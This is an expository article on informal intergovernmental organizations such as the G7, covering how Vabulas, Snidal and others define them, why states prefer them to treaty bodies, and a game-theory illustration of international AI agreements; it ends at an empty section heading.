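# Informal intergovernmental organizations and their use in governing AI

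## What an informal intergovernmental organization is

The leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States meet every year as the Group of Seven (G7), and their ministers meet in between. The G7 has no charter, headquarters or staff of its own, but its members use it to agree on positions on finance, security and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Political scientists call such a body an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO). IIGOs are now common. *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, published in The Loop, gives an estimate of more than 200 active ones.

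*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) gives the most carefully documented definition of an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO), a concept the two political scientists had set out in a 2013 article. It describes an IIGO as a high-level association of three or more states whose members share explicit expectations and meet repeatedly, without a treaty or a permanent secretariat (the standing staff that runs an organization between meetings).

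### The formal organization and its informal counterpart

Researchers who count formal organizations usually start from the Correlates of War project, an academic project that collects data on conflict and relations between states. It defines a formal intergovernmental organization (FIGO) as one that has three or more member states, is founded on a legal agreement between them, and holds regular meetings through an independent institution such as a secretariat. The United Nations, NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency all meet this definition. Vabulas and Snidal designed their definition of an informal organization as its counterpart, so it also has three parts, which cover members, the founding agreement and staff.

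States join a formal organization by ratifying its treaty. Informal bodies such as the G7 have no treaty to ratify, so who attends matters much more. Vabulas and Snidal count a body as an IIGO only if heads of government, ministers, ambassadors or others who can commit their state politically regularly attend at least some of its meetings. They consider a person's authority much more than their title. Central bank governors qualify but central bank supervisors do not, so the list includes the Group of Ten, where governors meet finance ministers, and excludes the International Conference of Banking Supervisors. Companies, non-governmental organizations and other international organizations may observe or even belong, as long as states remain the main members. The relationship must also be multilateral. Vabulas and Snidal therefore exclude the summits between China and the European Union, where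 one state meets the representatives of an organization, and the Belt and Road Forum, which they regard as the foreign policy initiative of a single state.

The members must also have made clear why they meet. A communiqué, a declaration, a memorandum of understanding or even a website is enough evidence of this. The "Asian Tigers" do not qualify as an organization, because outside commentators grouped them together. A body with a founding treaty does not qualify either, and Vabulas and Snidal check for one in the United Nations Treaty Series, the published register of international agreements. They accept even a document called a "charter" or an "act" as evidence of informal expectations, provided that it creates no legal obligation.

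Members of an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO) need only expect to meet again. The earliest IIGO Vabulas and Snidal have identified is the Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers that began in 1815. Its members met when they had something to discuss. An IIGO has no permanent office and no staff with authority of their own, which limits what it can do more than anything else does.

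### Delegation

States delegate when they authorize an international body to act, decide or interpret on their behalf. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, stress that states grant this authority in advance, typically in the agreement that sets up the body, and that granting it differs from making a promise. The United Nations convention on migrant workers does both, as its first 71 articles list what states promise to do and later articles establish a committee whose authority each state may accept to a greater or lesser degree.

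A meeting of governments can do only what those governments agree to do, but people with delegated authority can act between meetings, and sometimes against a member's wishes. A secretariat may draft the budget, propose new policies, vet applicants for membership or start proceedings against a state that has not paid. The general secretariat of the Andean Community, a group of South American countries, can take a member state to the Andean Court. Inspectors can establish facts that a government would prefer to hide, as they did in Iraq under programmes that the UN Security Council imposed. A court can decide what an ambiguous rule means in a particular case and bind both sides to its decision, which also creates a little new law.

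In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rank such powers on two scales. The scale for disputes runs from political bargaining, through mediation and non-binding arbitration, to courts with general jurisdiction. The scale for making and carrying out rules runs from a forum for negotiations, through recommendations, monitoring and technical standards, to binding regulations and central enforcement. An IIGO is at or very near the bottom of both.

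Delegated authority need not be binding. For Bradley and Kelley, it includes the authority to give advice, do research or issue resolutions that no state has to follow. Even under this broad definition, they find at most a minimal delegation in the G7 summits, because the leaders have granted the group no authority in advance.

A treaty does not always involve delegation. Koremenos finds that almost half of a large set of agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. The rest are legally binding but delegate nothing. A state can therefore join a treaty without handing over authority. An IIGO involves neither a treaty nor delegation.

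### Pooling, soft pooling and orchestration

States can also give up some control to one another by making decisions jointly, which Hooghe and Marks (2014) call pooling in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*. How far states pool depends on the voting rule, whether each state must ratify the result, and whether the result is binding. A state that pools authority risks being outvoted, while a state that delegates it risks the agent pursuing its own aims.

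A formal intergovernmental organization (FIGO) can have as little authority as any informal body. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 formal organizations on pooling (members giving up their vetoes) and delegation (members giving authority to staff), and found practically no correlation between the two (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which negotiates rules for shipping, decides by simple majority and ranks in the top tenth of the sample for pooling, but its staff of about 300 do little more than support the committees of member states. In the Andean Community, the secretariat is powerful but the members have kept their vetoes. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) has a charter and a secretariat, which make it formal by any definition, but it scores zero on both measures. Its staff have no formal part in setting the agenda in any of the areas that Hooghe and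 Marks examined.

Hooghe and Marks separate pooling from delegation, which is the more useful approach for informal bodies because it leaves room to ask whether states can decide things together without an agent. Some writers, including Bradley and Kelley, treat pooling as a form of delegation. Their view is defensible, since a country outside the UN Security Council has handed decisions to the states that sit on it much as it might hand them to officials.

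In *Soft Pooling*, a chapter in Abbott and Biersteker's *Informal Governance in World Politics*, Snidal and Vabulas (2024) argue that members of an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO) make decisions by consensus and express them in declarations or memoranda of understanding. The members regard these decisions as politically binding, but they have no legal obligation to follow them and give no one authority to carry them out. Snidal and Vabulas call this practice soft pooling. It allows states to make international commitments while giving up little of their freedom of action.

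An informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO) has slightly less authority than the term suggests. On the scale that Hooghe and Marks use, an organization that decides everything unanimously scores zero for pooling because each member keeps its veto, so an IIGO that works by consensus would also score zero. A member that departs from a position it has publicly shared still faces political consequences. In their conference draft *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) attribute these consequences to reputation, since a government that breaks an informal promise may have more trouble negotiating a formal treaty later. How much this matters will vary with the issue and the government.

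A body without staff can still get work done by persuading another body to do it. Orchestration means steering another institution through endorsement, requests and support, without legal authority over it. Hagebölling (2021), an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that states use IIGOs such as the G7 and the Group of Twenty (G20), a wider forum of large economies, to govern indirectly, with their combined power and influence behind the request. For example, the G20 cannot instruct the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but its members include the Fund's largest shareholders, so the Fund's management has strong reason to listen. This works because states had already given the IMF a treaty, money and a staff. An IIGO that wants to use orchestration to get inspections or research done has to find an institution that can do them.

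### The spectrum and the dimensions of legalization

States can choose from many forms of cooperation between none at all and something like the European Union. The table condenses a longer one in the 2011 draft.

| Arrangement | What holds it together | Meetings and staff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No organization | Nothing; each state helps itself | Chance contacts | A theoretical extreme |
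| Tacit norms | An understanding that nobody has spelled out | None | Customary international law |
| Oral agreement or communiqué | An explicit understanding without legal force | A conference, no independent secretariat | The Plaza communiqué on exchange rates |
| Conference series | An agreed agenda for invited guests | A limited run of meetings, borrowed secretariat | The Earth Summit |
| IIGO | Expectations that the members share | Recurrent meetings, no independent secretariat | The G20 |
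| FIGO | A treaty | Regular meetings, independent secretariat | NATO |
| Autonomous organization | A treaty that creates institutions able to make and enforce rules | Regular legislative meetings, independent secretariat | The European Union |

The order is approximate because formality has several components, which do not always increase together. Vabulas and Snidal treat the IIGO and the FIGO as ideal types that few real bodies match exactly.

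Abbott and colleagues describe the legal side of an arrangement more finely, by measuring its degree of legalization on three dimensions. Obligation is high when a commitment binds states under international law. Precision is high when the rules are unambiguous about what conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is high when third parties have authority to apply and interpret the rules, resolve disputes and perhaps make further rules. Commitments that are weak on one or more of these dimensions are called soft law.

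The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three dimensions of obligation, precision and delegation. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer binds its parties to precise rules but delegates little. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs agreed on principles for security in Europe, is fairly precise, but its signatories explicitly stated that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Abbott and colleagues place the G7 at the bottom, low on every dimension, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power.

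That may be true of the G7, but it isn't true of all IIGOs. An IIGO has low obligation and low delegation by definition, but its members can be as precise as they like. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for instance, follow a common export policy for a tightly specified list of items. This makes the regime much closer to the Helsinki Final Act than to a sphere of influence.

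Precise wording matters more for an informal body than for a formal one. Domestic law can use a vague standard such as "due care" because courts decide what it means. Where states have set up no court or agency, Abbott and colleagues point out, governments usually interpret for themselves the norms meant to govern their own conduct. If an IIGO's commitments are loosely worded, each member can decide for itself that it has complied.

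Low obligation limits how states can respond when another state departs from a non-binding declaration. They may object or retaliate politically, but they cannot bring a legal claim or seek a legal remedy. The declaration can still be as demanding as a treaty, because the two can have the same content.

### What falls outside the definition

Several kinds of body can be confused with an IIGO, and the distinction matters most for conference series. Participants in these series, who often include civil society groups, are invited guests rather than members. Vabulas and Snidal excluded conference series for this reason in their 2011 draft, but added that a series may become an IIGO if it acquires some organizational structure. Their later codebook excludes series on the basis of purpose. The excluded series have an immediate, specific aim and a limited life, such as the nineteenth-century conferences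 at which states negotiated over the international monetary system, whereas an IIGO's purpose is open-ended.

In a transgovernmental network, regulators or other officials deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Election officials in Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands have one, for example. Vabulas and Snidal exclude these networks because their members work on administrative and technical questions and cannot commit their states to broad policy. This distinction is sound in principle but can be hard to apply. The 2011 draft lists the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for banks, as an IIGO, while *Informality in Global Governance*, Abbott and Biersteker's introduction to their 2024 collection, cites it as a transgovernmental network.

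The definition also excludes groups inside formal organizations. Examples are the "Friends of Fish", a bloc of countries that bargain together within the World Trade Organization, and the contact groups that form around the UN Security Council. Such groups may be as informal as the G7, but they exist to organize negotiation inside a body that already has a treaty and a staff, so counting them as cooperation without either would be misleading. Abbott and Biersteker distinguish informality "of" institutions, which includes IIGOs, from informality "within" them.

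The Correlates of War list omits bodies created by other organizations, which specialists call emanations. The best known are the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme, which were created by the United Nations rather than directly by states. In 2011, Vabulas and Snidal proposed judging emanations case by case, since one might be loose enough to count as informal. They have since required an IIGO to be a standalone body, which leaves less room for emanations to qualify.

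Public-private initiatives are not IIGOs either, because companies and non-governmental organizations take part in them as partners of the states. One example is the Kimberley Process, which deals with the trade in conflict diamonds. Abbott and Biersteker count far more of these initiatives than IIGOs, and writing on informal governance often discusses the two together.

### Mixed types and substitutes for a secretariat

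Some intergovernmental organizations have a treaty or a secretariat but not both. The Eurogroup, in which the finance ministers of the euro countries meet, has had a treaty basis since 2009 but has no secretariat. The Asia-Pacific Group, which works against money laundering, has a secretariat but no treaty. Vabulas and Snidal use the term IIGO only for "pure" cases that have neither, and they publish a list of well over 200 borderline cases with a reason for rejecting each.

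*Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) uses the term more broadly, for organizations that typically lack a large bureaucracy and a firm grounding in international law. Its examples include the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the Financial Stability Board, both of which maintain a secretariat. Yet APEC is also among the 72 organizations that Hooghe and Marks selected for having a formal structure and permanent staff. The broad definition covers more of the organizations that matter in practice, but the narrow one is better for studying what states can achieve without an agent. Even a small secretariat may do some of the work that an observer would otherwise credit to the meetings.

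IIGOs still need someone to arrange meetings and circulate papers. In many of them the rotating chair does this, as in the G20, where the country presiding each year provides a temporary secretariat. Individual members may take on part of the work for longer, as Australia and France do by hosting the annual plenary sessions of the Australia Group, an export-control body. Other IIGOs borrow staff. The Global Forum on Migration and Development has a small support unit in Geneva, hosted by the International Organization for Migration, which has no influence over the Forum. The Alliance of Small Island States has worked out of the chair's mission to the United Nations, and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism has relied on a "virtual" secretariat that can only organize meetings.

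According to Vabulas and Snidal, an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO) can have staff support if the arrangement is not permanent, although the parties may renew it, and if the staff assist the members without controlling them. A named secretariat with its own permanent address does not meet these conditions, so the Regional Cooperation Council, which has a secretariat in Sarajevo, is not an IIGO. Permanent staff hired by the organization itself do not meet them either. The Indian Ocean Rim Association has a permanent secretary general who assigns work and manages the budget, which is enough to rule it out.

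These substitutes let members avoid an independent bureaucracy but leave them somewhat dependent on whoever holds the chair. The 2011 draft notes that a government that hosts in rotation tends to want more say over the agenda.

### How the definition changed

Vabulas and Snidal revised their 2013 definition in their 2021 dataset paper. It now requires "recurrent" rather than "regular" meetings, to make clear that a body need not keep to a precise schedule and may even lapse for some years before resuming. They also dropped groups inside formal organizations, which they say they had included in error.

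The minimum of three states is also new. The earlier work included bodies with only two members, on the grounds that the Correlates of War project gave no clear theoretical reason for excluding them. Counts of formal and informal organizations now use the same minimum.

The 2011 draft also accepted an unspoken understanding among the members, whereas the current definition requires explicit expectations. The draft counted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, as an IIGO that had run for 47 years on a borrowed secretariat. Because the General Agreement was itself a treaty, it could not qualify under the current definition. Lists and totals from the earlier and later work therefore do not match well.

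### A checklist

A body is an IIGO if the answer to every question below is yes.

1. **Members.** Do three or more states belong to it as its main members? Do people who can commit those states politically attend at least some of the meetings? Does it stand on its own, outside any formal organization?
2. **Expectations.** Have the members stated a common and open-ended purpose, in a communiqué, a declaration or some similar text? Did they do so without a founding treaty?
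3. **Meetings.** Do the members expect to meet again? Do they manage without a permanent secretariat, so that any staff who help them are on loan and have no authority over them?

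## Why states choose an organization without delegated authority

### What formal organizations offer

Formal organizations give states two things that informal ones mostly lack, which Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal called centralization and independence in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998). Centralization means one standing body does work that states would otherwise have to arrange among themselves each time. Independence means this body has some autonomy from the governments that created it.

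Vabulas and Snidal find that an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO) can provide three of the five kinds of centralization on Abbott and Snidal's list. Its members can produce something jointly, such as a set of best practices, combine what they know, and work out common norms. The other two kinds, running operations and supporting day-to-day dealings between states, require a staff. Independence also requires a staff, and it matters most where members distrust each other. A government that suspects another of cheating will not accept that government's own report, but both may accept the findings of inspectors who work for neither.

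In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson had earlier studied single agreements that fall short of a ratified treaty, including oral bargains and expired treaties that states still observe. As Vabulas and Snidal report, he saw informality as a way to reduce obstacles to cooperation. Negotiators need not provide for every contingency, and a government that breaks its word suffers less political damage than it would for breaking a treaty. The drawbacks he saw were that governments can abandon informal agreements more easily and that, by skipping the ratification debate, they build no public support at home and face less scrutiny.

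Vabulas and Snidal apply this reasoning to organizations, whose members meet again and can adjust their agreements. They assume that states prefer weaker institutions, other things being equal, and create independent agencies only when they have to. Much of the later disagreement is about that assumption.

### Six reasons for informality and their costs

Vabulas and Snidal (2013) argue in *Organization without delegation* that states use informal intergovernmental organizations to stay flexible, protect their sovereignty, control information, act quickly, keep bureaucracy small, and manage uncertainty in a crisis, although each of these benefits has a drawback.

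Informal organizations are flexible because they have no treaty. Treaty negotiators try to foresee what may change and write rules for it, while members of an informal body can revise their expectations at the next meeting. They can also change the membership. The G7 became the G8 when Russia joined in 1997, and the other members expelled Russia after its 2014 invasion of Crimea. Members of a formal organization find it much harder to exclude a state once they have admitted it. But governments can also easily leave an informal arrangement, so their partners will hesitate to make costly plans that depend on it. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) concede in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* that IIGOs may be less effective than formal organizations at making commitments credible.

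A state also loses some freedom of action when it accepts an international commitment or authority, a loss known as a sovereignty cost. IIGOs keep this loss small because no court can rule against a member and no secretariat can expand the organization's mandate. But the other members keep the same freedom, so a government that wants to hold them to their commitments has to give up some of its own. Vabulas and Snidal interpret the history of trade rules this way, with governments starting from the loosely organized General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and coming to want stronger enforcement as they learned the benefits of cooperation.

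Control over information lets states keep it secret or share it openly. Western intelligence services formed the Club de Berne in 1971, apparently to exchange classified material on terrorism and subversion, and have disclosed little about it since. The Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety, by contrast, offered governments an open place to exchange ideas. Members of both groups could decide whom to admit and what to publish. When members choose secrecy, parliaments cannot hold governments to promises they have never seen, and states outside the group cannot tell whether members have kept them.

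The Cartagena Group, 27 countries that wanted an ambitious outcome from the UN climate negotiations, chose to meet informally partly for speed. Cutting carbon emissions could have started a fight in any national ratification process, and meeting informally let the members avoid ratification. The abstract of the 2013 article describes the saving as one of "short term transaction costs". The words "short term" matter because governments that agree something quickly at a summit may still need a law, a budget and a parliamentary majority to carry it out. In *Informal governance in international organizations*, the introduction to the same journal issue, Stone (2013) writes that states choose informal bodies when they value rapid decisions and confidentiality more than efficient implementation and consistency.

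Cost is one reason for states to avoid a bureaucracy, but the main reason is control, since officials can develop preferences of their own. Stone describes Jeffrey Chwieroth's study of IMF lending, which found that countries received substantially larger loans when their top economic officials had trained in Anglo-American economics departments. Chwieroth attributes this to the Fund's staff favouring people with the same training as themselves. An IIGO has no staff who could develop such preferences, but it also has nobody to run a programme, collect data or check compliance.

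In a crisis, governments are unsure what will happen next and what their partners want. A meeting without a fixed procedure lets leaders find out before they commit. It can also produce a focal point, a solution that each government adopts because it expects the others to. According to the South Korean government, the G20 states held a conference call when markets fell in August 2011. They published neither an agenda nor minutes, and states outside the call had no say in it. Vabulas and Snidal add that when several forums are available, powerful states can pick the one most likely to produce the solution they want.

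These six reasons explain why states might want informal bodies, but they explain less well why such bodies became common when they did, since governments have always valued speed and secrecy. *Supply of Informal International Governance* offers a complementary explanation: new communication technologies made informal governance cheaper and more feasible. Leaders who can confer by telephone or video have less need for a headquarters.

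### Complements and substitutes

An IIGO complements a formal organization when states' actions in one support their actions in the other. Vabulas and Snidal identify two main ways this happens. States that are unsure of each other's preferences can use the informal body to coordinate on a common position at low risk before they act through the formal one. They can also use it to set the formal organization's agenda. Large organizations deal with so many issues that members struggle to agree on priorities, and a coalition that has already agreed on its own priorities can get them adopted.

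According to Stone, most major policy innovations at the IMF appeared first in G7 announcements. Even after the G20 became the more prominent forum, G7 deputy finance ministers continued to hold conference calls before important IMF lending decisions.

An IIGO acts as a substitute when states use it in place of a formal organization, or to work against what the formal organization could achieve. Vabulas and Snidal expect this where states want more speed, flexibility or ambiguity than a formal body allows, and where they have little demand for enforcement. Demand may be low because the issue offers no temptation to cheat, because one state's cheating does not harm the others, or because governments refuse to let an outside observer into a sensitive area. In this last case, unlike the other two, the problem may well require an inspector even though the states do not want one. An informal body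 created for that reason will be easy to set up but poorly suited to its task.

A state's membership also affects whether an informal body complements a formal organization or substitutes for it. The members of the G8 also belonged to the IMF and the World Bank, so they could use the summit to build consensus before the larger meetings. Countries that belonged only to the IMF and the World Bank saw the great powers make decisions elsewhere and present them as settled, so for them the G8 had replaced the forums where they had a vote.

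The relationship between informal and formal organizations can also change over time. States may use an informal body to get around a formal organization's slow procedure now and still support that organization's goals in the long run. On a new issue, they may use informal meetings to learn whether they need a formal organization. Some may also keep an informal body going to prevent the creation of a formal one that would serve more countries.

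### The comparison from chemical weapons

In *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal illustrate their six reasons by comparing two cases, which Stone describes as parts of the chemical weapons regime. One is a formal monitoring regime with inclusive membership that promotes transparency and broad consent to standards. The other is an informal club of powerful states that share confidential information and coordinate informal enforcement.

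Stone names neither body, but both can be identified. The online publication E-International Relations cites the 2013 article for the claim that states created the Australia Group to complement the binding chemical and biological weapons regimes by helping national experts work together on technical questions. The formal monitoring regime for chemical weapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Australia Group, the Convention has 192 parties and a strong verification regime, and the independent Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees its implementation.

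The OPCW verifies whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Australia Group meets annually to make its participants' export licensing more effective, so that would-be proliferators cannot buy what they need. The group's participants accept no legally binding obligations, and they say the effectiveness of their cooperation depends solely on their shared commitment and the strength of their national measures.

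In June 2002 the Australia Group's members adopted guidelines, which the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes as formal but not legally binding. Under the "no undercut" rule, a member that wants to approve an export must first consult any member that has already refused the same export to the same country. Without such a rule, a buyer refused by one member could take the order to another. In the guidelines, members also reaffirmed the value of sharing intelligence on proliferation. Governments would be reluctant to share it in a body with 192 members, some of which the intelligence may be about.

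The comparison supports the claims about information and sovereignty fairly well. It is weaker evidence about why states choose one form over the other, because the Australia Group began in 1985, eight years before the Convention opened for signature, and its founders were not choosing between the two. The comparison also doesn't show how the Group would perform alone, because members have been able to leave verification to the OPCW since the Convention entered into force.

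When the Group had 25 members, none was African, and Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America had one each. Countries outside the Group could therefore find their imports restricted by it even if they had joined the Convention. Political divisions among members also affect the Group. A study of the Group at 40 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI (2025)) lists the effect of geopolitics on its work among the problems that call for reform.

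### An illustration with two AI agreements

Two invented agreements on AI show which problems states can solve without an agent. The numbers are only an illustration.

In the first, two states each choose a safety test that AI models must pass before companies can sell them. If both choose the same test, companies run it once and regulators can compare the results, so each state gains 3. If they choose different tests, each gains 1. Once both have adopted the same test, a state that switches alone falls from 3 to 1. Neither has a reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts without inspectors or penalties. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It is still a coordination game if each state prefers its own test, so that the state whose test is adopted gains 4 and the other gains 2, because switching alone would still leave either state with only 1. The states may argue for a long time about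 which test to adopt, but they will keep the one they choose.

In the second agreement, the two states promise to refrain from a dangerous kind of AI development. Each gets 3 per round if both keep the promise and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that each state holds back until it sees the other cheat, and then never holds back again. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight that a government gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). If the other state sees the cheating after one round, the cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

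3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice before retaliation begins. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. With a delay of *k* rounds, the condition is δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before the other state sees the cheating | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
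| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

The promise has the same legal status in every row. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.6 can keep an informal promise if they detect cheating after one round, but not if detection takes two rounds.

A treaty with penalties would help, but its effect also depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose a court fines the cheater in the first round after discovery. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a delay of two rounds, a fine of about 3.9 is enough to make restraint worthwhile. With a delay of four rounds, the fine has to be about 28.6, more than nine times what a state gains from a round of mutual restraint. Penalties can therefore make up for slow detection, but the fine needed soon becomes larger than any state is likely to accept.

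Research on treaties also suggests that legal enforcement clauses matter less than one might expect. Stone summarizes work by Barbara Koremenos, who examined treaties that lacked enforcement provisions even though the problem seemed to call for them. In the cases she studied in detail, enforcement happened anyway, sometimes through another organization and sometimes through a great power acting alone. Marcoux and Urpelainen found evidence that states also agree to enforcement provisions in environmental treaties that they are fairly confident nobody will use.

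The simplified model assumes two players who never mistake innocent conduct for cheating. If false alarms were possible, permanent retaliation would eventually end the agreement even if nobody had cheated. In a larger group, giving up restraint also punishes the members who kept their promise. Both complications make reliable information more valuable. An IIGO can work for mutual restraint if its members can observe one another quickly by their own means, but otherwise they need inspectors from outside the organization.

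### Does informality favour the strong?

The two states in each example so far have been equals. Stone starts with states of unequal power, and describes informality as a concession that weak states make to strong ones. His main subject is unwritten practice inside formal organizations such as the IMF, but he also applies the argument to the G7.

According to this argument, nobody believes a powerful state when it promises to follow rules that would seriously damage its interests, because it has attractive alternatives outside any organization. Weak states can make that promise credibly because they have fewer alternatives. This allows an exchange in which, in ordinary times, weak states have a larger share of the votes and other formal rights than their resources would justify. In return, they let the leading power take temporary control through informal channels when one of its vital interests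 is at stake.

If the leading power routinely uses informal control, weak states gain too little from membership and leave. If informal control becomes too difficult, the leading power may disengage, which makes the organization worth less to everyone. Stone therefore expects more informality where power is very unequal and where the leading state's interests are volatile. He thinks the European Union fits this pattern because its members govern security policy more informally than trade.

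According to Daugirdas and Linos (2023), powerful Western states turned to informal bodies and other alternatives to standard international organizations because they were tired of being outvoted by developing countries and found international bureaucracies rigid and expensive. One such alternative is the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition that the George W. Bush administration formed to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction.

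Vabulas and Snidal raise three objections to Stone. First, powerful states also create formal organizations and benefit from them. The World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, for example, favour advanced economies. Second, formal rules can give powerful states privileges. In the Inter-American Development Bank, for example, the United States can veto constitutional decisions. Third, weak states also use informal bodies. The Group of 77 (G77), a caucus of developing countries, has held up votes at the UN's trade and development conference until its demands were met.

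The first two objections only partly weaken Stone's argument. He claims that weak states get more formal influence than their resources would give them, which can be true even if the rules still favour the strong. The G77 is harder for him to explain, but it gains influence by combining its members' votes inside a formal organization, while the G7 gains influence by settling matters before a formal organization meets. Informality can help weak states make better use of formal rights they already have, but where no formal organization exists, they have no votes to combine.

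Vabulas and Snidal (2020) focus more on when states turn to informality than on who gains from it. They argue that informal intergovernmental organizations (IIGOs) are especially useful while the distribution of power is changing. Rising powers want more influence than the existing rules give them, established powers want to keep their privileges, and neither knows how far the change will go. Both can therefore prefer an arrangement that does not fix the terms for decades.

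The article distinguishes three strategies. Established powers use IIGOs among themselves to manage the existing order, as in the G7. Rising powers use them to demand a larger share, as in the BRICS group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Later, both sides join forums such as the G20, where rising powers get a greater voice in return for taking on more responsibility. Like-mindedness also affects which states become members. China's economic growth did not bring it into the G7, whose members see themselves as a community of shared political values. Johnstone (2024), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues more generally that an organization's degree of formality indicates something about how important like-mindedness is among its members and how they exercise power.

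Vabulas and Snidal support their account with data on the IIGOs created since 1990 that include the United States, China or both. About 35 per cent include the United States without China, 29 per cent include China without the United States, and 35 per cent include both. They also find an increase in the mixed type after 2008, as they expected. They call this evidence suggestive, which is about right, because the figures cover membership and a group that includes the United States but not China may have formed for reasons unrelated to China's rise.

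The BRICS also show a limit of the informal strategy. Members can jointly criticize the voting rules of the IMF and the World Bank through summits and declarations, but when they wanted an alternative source of finance, they created a formal organization, the New Development Bank.

### Roger's explanation from domestic politics

The explanations so far treat each state as a single actor, while Roger looks at who negotiates for it. He distinguishes politicians and the departments they run from independent agencies, such as securities regulators, whose unelected leaders have considerable freedom to make policy.

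Politicians, in his account, generally prefer treaties, because signing one looks impressive to voters and makes a policy harder for the next government to reverse. Independent agencies prefer informal arrangements, because ratifying a treaty brings legislators, lawyers and diplomats into their affairs. His account contradicts the assumption that states prefer weaker institutions whenever they can manage with them.

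Neither politicians nor agencies always get the form they prefer. A politician who faces many veto players (people or institutions able to block a change of policy) may settle for an informal body because a treaty would fail at home. An agency that must share its delegation with political departments may have to accept a more formal arrangement. Governments then bargain with each other, and if they disagree, the state with more bargaining power decides the form. This is often the state that would lose least if there were no agreement.

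Roger reads trade history differently from Vabulas and Snidal. After the Second World War, governments negotiated an International Trade Organization. American interest groups opposed it, and the makeup of Congress changed in 1948, so US policymakers built up the GATT as the second-best option. European states may have preferred a more formal design, but the United States was too important to the world economy for them to insist. In Roger's account, the weak institutions resulted from American domestic politics and had little to do with uncertainty about the value of cooperation.

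Roger tested the theory on 90 organizations that 25 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, created between 1950 and 2005. Using records of the founding negotiations, he scored each delegate +1 if they represented an independent agency and −1 if they represented any other body. He measured domestic constraints with an existing index of veto players. He weighted both measures by the size of each country's economy, a rough indicator of bargaining power, and compared them with measures of the problem each organization was meant to solve.

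| A one-standard-deviation increase in | Change in the probability that the organization is informal |
|---|---|
| Independence of the negotiators | About 20 per cent higher |
| Domestic constraints | About 13 per cent higher |
| Opportunity to cheat | About 15 per cent lower |
| Need for confidentiality | About 9 per cent lower |

States seem to avoid informal bodies where cheating is a danger, which supports the functional explanation that states choose the form that suits the problem. The result on confidentiality counts against that explanation, because it is the opposite of Vabulas and Snidal's expectation that secrecy makes informality more attractive. Uncertainty and the need for speed had no statistically significant effect. The findings on negotiators and domestic constraints held when Roger used other statistical methods and measures.

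There are reasons to be cautious about Roger's findings. He had detailed records of who negotiated, but had to infer the nature of the problem from general descriptions. He scored the need for confidentiality as high for any organization that dealt with security or monetary issues, and as low for others described with words such as "technology" or "studies". Crude measures like these can hide a real effect, so the failure of some functional predictions is weaker evidence than the success of his own predictions. Because the economic weights build unequal power into the measures, the main test is better evidence about domestic politics than about bargaining between states. His sample also leaves out every organization with a founding member outside the 25 countries, including the G20 and the BRICS, and his definition of an informal organization is broader than that of Vabulas and Snidal.

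The two explanations also overlap. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) include bypassing domestic political constraints among the reasons states use IIGOs, and the Cartagena Group fits both explanations. Distinguishing between them requires cases where their predictions differ.

One test is to compare organizations that deal with the same problem. If the problem determines the form, they should be about equally formal everywhere. Roger points out that regional bodies for money laundering, banking and metrology (the science of measurement) often differ in formality, which favours his explanation. Another test is to see what happens when the negotiators change. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe had long preferred informal cooperation. When trade officials became more involved, competition policy reached the agenda of the World Trade Organization, but resistance from developing countries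 soon ended the attempt to address it there.

The problems that informal bodies handle offer a further test. If states match the form to the problem, these bodies should mostly handle problems that need little enforcement. If Roger is right, some will handle problems that clearly need inspectors, because a legislature would have rejected a treaty or an agency wanted to keep control. The most revealing cases are therefore those in which governments chose an informal body even though cheating was tempting and hard to detect. Records of the negotiations could then show whether the governments thought they could manage without inspectors, or wanted a treaty but could not get one approved at home.

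## How many there are, how long they last and when they become formal

Vabulas and Snidal's IIGO 2.0 dataset describes 149 informal intergovernmental organizations that states have created since 1815 and records what had become of each by 2017. Researchers need a list like this to test explanations of why states choose informal organizations.

### How Vabulas and Snidal built the list

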